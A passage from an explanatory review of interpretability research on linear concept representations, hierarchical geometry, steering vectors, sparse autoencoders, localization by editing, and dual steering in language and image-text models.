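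In a reply, Park conceded that the first version lacked sufficient baselines and described the new ones. With a randomly chosen parent, the angle was no longer 90 degrees, so high dimension alone didn't explain the result. But with shuffled words in nested sets, the angle was still 90 degrees, as the critics had said, because the same words went into both the parent's vector and the child's. Park and colleagues then split the data so that a child's words were no longer automatically among those used for its parent. After that, the angle was still 90 degrees for the real words but not for the shuffled ones.

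The joy and sadness example was partly an artifact of plotting. According to Park, the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, far from the zero expected for a parent and child. The critic also relayed the group's argument that joy and sadness needn't be opposites, since some contexts make both more likely. The critic accepted that the new controls were much better but still worried about steering. In Park's framework, steering from sadness to joy would use the joy vector minus the sadness vector, so the two needn't be opposites.

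I think the split-data test handles the parent-child case well, since nesting and high dimension were the two obvious sources of artefacts. It shows that a vector estimated from some animal words also fits others, but not why the model represents those words similarly.

### Hierarchy from word counts

Park and colleagues derived the right angles from what a concept vector should do when someone uses it to steer a model. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived nearly the same geometry from how often words appear near each other. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more. For example, after adjusting for how common each word is, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". On average, the tendency to co-occur falls roughly exponentially with distance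 in the hierarchy.

Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words around it. These vectors come approximately from the main patterns, or eigenvectors, in a table of word co-occurrences. Nava and Wyart proved that if co-occurrence depends only on the distance between words in a regular tree, these patterns follow the tree's branches. Apart from patterns that depend only on a word's level in the tree, the strongest pattern separates the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. In tests on many small trees from WordNet, both word2vec and Gemma-2B matched the predicted patterns much better than shuffled words did.

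Nava and Wyart then built artificial vectors using only the fitted co-occurrence curve and ran Park's parent-child test on them. Even without noise, the steps from parent to child were almost but not exactly perpendicular to the parent, while steps from shuffled parents weren't close to perpendicular. So the near-right angles in Gemma don't require any mechanism specific to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also report similar main patterns in Gemma without whitening, which counts against the idea that whitening creates all of the hierarchical structure.

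The two accounts are compatible. Park's theorem is that clean steering implies right angles. The converse doesn't follow, so right angles could arise from word counts whether or not they help the model do anything. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive the geometry. That is harder to establish because their proofs apply to word2vec-style vectors, and they acknowledge that extending the theory to the training of modern language models remains a challenge. Their account also leaves out how a model uses context to interpret ambiguous words.

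### Names and middle layers

Park's hierarchy tests used single tokens at the last layer, which excludes most names. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for hierarchies in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models, with items such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". They covered places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each of these subjects and each level of the hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from an item's vector to its parent's. They then inverted the map to get a vector for each parent and tested these vectors on branches they had not used for fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

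Using only items for which the models already gave the correct parent, the researchers identified the right parent 53% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and subject. They also tried to change the models' answers. To make a model place Paris in Germany, for example, they would subtract the vector for "part of France" and add the one for "part of Germany". This succeeded in 12% to 75% of cases. They got Llama 3.1 8B to identify Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but failed to get it to identify LeBron James as a tennis player.

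The gap between reading and changing was largest in Qwen3 14B. For organisms, Sakata and colleagues read the parent correctly 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. Maps fitted on one subject often worked for reading parents in another, but worked much less well for changing answers. So hierarchies are not confined to the last layer or to single tokens, but these results don't extend Park's theorem, because the tests measured whether a linear map can recover a parent, not whether parents and steps are perpendicular.

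### A hierarchical autoencoder

Muchane and colleagues used the hierarchical picture to redesign the sparse autoencoder. A standard one learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few of them. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature such as "dog" tends to split into many narrow ones. Their version instead writes

corgi = dog + (corgi given dog),

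where the second part is the adjustment that distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

Each top-level feature has its own small dictionary in a space of only four or eight dimensions. The autoencoder uses that dictionary only when the top-level feature is active, and picks one entry from it. "Corgi" can therefore never be active without "dog". The extra detail requires little computation because most of the small dictionaries are unused at any given time.

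Muchane and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the vectors better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level features. Some of the hierarchies it learned are looser than Park's definition, because the lower features are topics related to the higher one rather than kinds of it. For example, "divorce" and "engagement" were beneath "marriage", and "Stanford" was beneath "Bay Area".

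They also tested whether the autoencoder used the same features for the same sentence in different languages. They compared the eight strongest features at the end of each sentence and counted those that appeared in only one language, which gives a number from 0 to 16. For English and French, the average was 8.4 with the hierarchical design and 9.8 with the standard one, so the two languages shared about 3.8 of their eight strongest features with the hierarchical design and 3.1 with the standard one, a modest improvement.

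The training also included a penalty, based on Park's earlier result about separable concepts, that discourages overlap between the direction that detects one top-level feature and the direction that writes another into the reconstruction. The penalty was meant to produce features that combine cleanly, but Muchane and colleagues write that they don't know how to measure this and are unsure whether the penalty achieves it. It did greatly reduce the number of features that were never active. The penalty doesn't apply between a feature and its own small dictionary, where the hierarchy theorem predicts right angles, so the better reconstruction supports the idea of adding detail to a broad concept more than it supports the predicted angles.

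## What a successful intervention shows

When Park and colleagues added a gender vector to LLaMA-2's context vector, the model came to favour "queen" over "king". Researchers often use edits like this to study how a model works inside. They edit the internal vectors at a place that might be responsible for a behaviour, and if the behaviour changes as expected, they conclude that it resides there. This conclusion is called localization. Wang and Veitch asked how strongly a successful edit supports it.

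### Editing at random places

Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already given some reason for doubt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing to estimate which layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, held each of 652 facts, then tried to overwrite the facts at various layers. The average success score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. Once they took the choice of layer into account, the tracing results explained only another 0.1% of the variation in success.

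Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness using the TruthfulQA questions and Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of the first LLaMA model. Alpaca has 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They followed an existing method that trains a linear probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes an answer, the method shifts the outputs of those heads along the average difference between their outputs for true and false answers.

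Editing the chosen heads made the answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Wang and Veitch also made the same kind of edit at 16 randomly drawn sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random ones often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This is weaker evidence that truthfulness resides in the chosen heads than it looks, because the same measurements determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. Where a probe does badly, the average difference used in the edit may be mostly noise, so the edit may fail even if a better edit at that head would succeed.

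A fairer test compares the best possible edits at each place. To find them, Wang and Veitch used a standard fine-tuning method that makes true answers more likely relative to false ones, and restricted it to the heads under test. The edited output of a layer is

r_new = r + (a·o) Σ_h W_h b_h,

where r is the layer's usual output, o contains the outputs of all its heads, and W_h is the matrix that passes head h's output on to the rest of the model. The vector b_h is the edit at head h, and a·o sets its strength. Training chooses a and b_h, but b_h has to be zero for every head outside the set.

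With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning with no restriction on the heads. However, so did many of the random sets, including ones that had seemed useless before. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of them also matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, though none had an accurate probe.

The single-head result is a little less extreme than it sounds. The edit writes to one head, but its strength a·o depends on every head in the layer, so it can use information about truthfulness from the others. The usual inference still fails, because edits at the chosen heads could also use this information and did no better than edits at random heads.

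The experiment shows that changing a behaviour by editing part of a model doesn't prove that the behaviour resides there. One counterexample is enough, even though it concerns one model and one behaviour. Editing the chosen heads can make Alpaca more truthful, but so can editing many others. Anyone who wanted to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads would need to show that those heads are necessary for it, or even that no others would work. Editing the chosen heads did give slightly better multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows", but they don't consider the evidence rigorous.

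They also conclude that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable. This seems too strong if localizing truthfulness means finding where the model normally produces truthful answers. Fine-tuning might create a new route to truthful answers at almost any head. If so, we can't tell from successful edits where the original route is or whether it is spread out.

### Does this undermine Park's steering test?

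Wang and Veitch do not discuss Park's 2024 steering experiment, so applying their argument to it requires inference. Park and colleagues made a claim about a direction, not a location in the model, and predicted that other concepts would stay fixed. They also computed the direction from word pairs instead of training it to produce the desired output, so they had much less freedom to get a successful result than Wang and Veitch had with their edits.

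The comparison with random alternatives is still useful. Half of all possible directions raise the score of "queen" relative to "king", so it means little by itself that the gender vector does too. It is more informative that the vector barely changed the score of "King" relative to "king".

The 15 prompts are less evidence than their number suggests. By the log-odds formula, adding a given vector shifts the log-odds between the two words in a pair by the same amount in every context, so all 15 prompts had to agree. The log-odds test measures angles between word vectors, much like the heatmap of concept directions. It could have failed, but it gives little evidence about what happens to the model's output in different contexts.

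### Score differences are not probabilities

In 2026, Park and colleagues made a related criticism of the earlier test. They write that linear methods have had mixed results, are often brittle, and usually do worse than fine-tuning, citing Wang and Veitch, Hase and colleagues, and others. They also point out that the difference between two words' scores doesn't determine their probabilities, because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary.

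The toy model with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1) can illustrate this. Add a neutral word, such as "friend", at (3, 0), and start from the context vector (0, 0), which gives each of the five words a probability of 20%. Steering by (2, −2) raises the scores of "queen" and "reine" by 4 and leaves those of "king" and "roi" at 0. By the 2024 test, this is a perfect gender edit. But the score of "friend" rises by 6, and its probability goes from 20% to about 78%. (With the fifth word included, the covariance formula no longer gives (2, −2), but this vector still meets Park's definition of a steering direction.)

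An ideal edit would move probability from "king" to "queen" and from "roi" to "reine" while leaving "friend" at 20%. No context vector in this two-coordinate model can do that. Suppose instead that "friend" is at (3, 0, 1) and the other words have a third coordinate of zero. The ideal edit is now possible, and the remaining problem is how to find it.

### Dual steering

Park and colleagues' answer is to steer a different vector, which they compute from the context vector by the dual map

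φ(λ) = E[γ | λ].

φ is the average of all the word vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. In the toy model, φ starts at (1.8, 0.4, 0.2). The second coordinate is the total probability of the two French words, and the third is the probability of "friend". Raising only the first coordinate therefore changes gender without changing either of those probabilities.

Moving in a straight line has different effects in the two spaces. Park and colleagues tested this with CLIP-type models, which match captions to images and also use a softmax. Halfway between the context vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog", the model gives high probability to pictures of black-and-white dogs. If the midpoint is taken between the two values of φ instead, the model gives an even mixture of the two original distributions, so black dogs and white dogs both stay likely.

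Ordinary steering adds a probe β directly to the context vector λ. Dual steering adds it to φ instead:

φ(λ_new) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

Probes and word vectors both multiply context vectors, so probes belong in the same space as φ, which is an average of word vectors. This preserves the distinction between probes and steering vectors that Yao and colleagues insist on.

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering changes other concepts as little as possible, under two assumptions. The first is that the probe is exact, so P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b) for every context vector λ, where σ is the function that turns log-odds into probabilities. The second is that every counterfactual pair splits its probability in the same proportion. If "queen" has 90% of the combined probability of "king" and "queen", then "reine" must have 90% of the combined probability of "roi" and "reine".

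To measure off-target change, they treat each pair as a single item, so the toy model has three items: the English pair, the French pair and "friend". They then compare the probabilities of these items before and after steering using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are the same.

The proof looks for the smallest change in the whole output distribution among context vectors with a given probe value, β·λ = c. The gradient of the KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, this gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps β·λ fixed, so it must be a multiple of β. That is the dual steering rule. The divergence also splits into two parts:

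total change = m₀ × (change in the concept) + (off-target change),

where m₀ is the original total probability of the pairs. Because the probe is exact, fixing its value also fixes the change in the concept. The context vector with the smallest total change is therefore also the one with the smallest off-target change.

Ordinary steering has no such guarantee. It is connected to the KL divergence in the opposite direction, where the multiplier is the total probability of the pairs after steering. Steering can reduce this total by moving probability to neutral words, such as "friend" in the example.

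### From the 2024 rule to the 2026 method

In practice, Park and colleagues follow the dual path in small steps. For a small ε, the step Δλ has to satisfy

Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ,

where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. At λ = 0, every score is zero and every word is equally likely, so this is the plain covariance of the vocabulary, Cov(γ). If the probe is the word-side direction γ_W, the step is

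Δλ = ε Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W,

which is the 2024 steering rule. The earlier rule is therefore dual steering's first step from a context that says nothing about the next word. It then keeps going in the same direction and uses that direction for every context, while dual steering recomputes the direction as the probabilities change.

The table compares the methods in the three-coordinate toy model, starting from equal probabilities. The steering strengths are chosen so that each method multiplies the odds of "queen" over "king" by about 55.

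| Steering | Vector added to the context | Odds of "roi" over "king" | Probability of "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 20% |
| Ordinary, with the probe | (2, 0, 0) | 7 | 46% |
| The earlier example | (2, −2, 0) | 1 | 78% |
| 2024 covariance rule | (2, −2, −4) | 1 | 6% |
| Dual steering | about (2, −2, −2.7) | 1 | 20% |

The covariance rule starts in the right direction but then lowers the probability of "friend" too much. Dual steering reaches the ideal edit here because both assumptions hold exactly and the model can represent that edit.

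Real models present another difficulty. Because φ is an average of word vectors, it can't go beyond them. Suppose that a model expects only "father" or "uncle" as the next word. The weighted covariance then contains almost no difference between male and female words, and the equation for the step has no solution. Park and colleagues get round this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix:

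(Cov[γ | λ] + αI) v = β.

They take a short step along v, recompute the covariance and repeat. If the variance in the direction of β is zero, then v = β/α, so the method begins as ordinary steering, which spreads probability over more words until some female words are likely enough for dual steering to work.

### Tests on text and images

Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model, and MetaCLIP-2, an image-and-text model. For Gemma, they took contexts from web text and used steering to change verb forms and to switch from English to French, with more than 300 word pairs. For MetaCLIP-2, the contexts were captions and the possible outputs were images, either coloured shapes or ordinary photographs. They built the probes from the average difference between contexts with and without the target concept, computed from either λ or φ.

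Park and Veitch steered Gemma towards third-person verbs after the text "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Partway through, ordinary steering gave much of the probability to "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". They also steered "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog in MetaCLIP-2. Ordinary steering for a while ranked a picture of a cat and a dog together first, while dual steering moved more directly to pictures of dogs.

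They compared the two methods at equal probabilities of the target concept, using three measures of off-target change: the total probability of the counterfactual pairs, which should stay constant; the KL divergence between the off-target distributions; and the change in the ranking of off-target items. Dual steering generally did better on all three. The KL result is the least surprising, since dual steering is designed to minimize that divergence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for real models, which satisfy the assumptions only roughly.

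Ordinary steering does about as well when the total probability of the pairs stays nearly constant, for instance because almost all the probability starts on the pairs and the probe favours them over neutral words. Probes built from context vectors often meet this condition. Even then, the ranking of off-target items can change considerably.

The tests don't include the 2024 covariance rule, so they don't show how much recomputing the covariance at each step helps. Dual steering also depends on a good probe. Along the steering paths, the target concept was usually less likely than in natural contexts with the same probe value, so the probes were not exact. Like the 2024 theory, the method applies only to the softmax layer. The tests measured effects on the next word or image, not on whole answers like those Wang and Veitch scored.

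### Control and explanation

Better control of a model still doesn't explain how it arrives at its output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) examines whether parts of a network play the roles of variables in a simpler causal model. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them. A researcher runs it on 4 + 5 + 6, takes the internal vector that supposedly holds 9, and inserts it into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should become 12. Geiger and colleagues note that success in such swaps implies an ability to control the network, but the converse doesn't hold. Steering can push a network into states that no input produces, or use a vector that is the same for every input and so carries no information about the input. Park and Veitch's framework doesn't specify which parts of a network play which roles.

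Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that successful steering establishes a means of control, but that claiming a model represents the concept requires further evidence, such as effects that are specific to the concept and carry over to new kinds of data. Park's off-target measures provide some evidence of specificity. The Gemma tests provide weaker evidence that the effects carry over, because the training and test contexts came from the same collection of web text. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.
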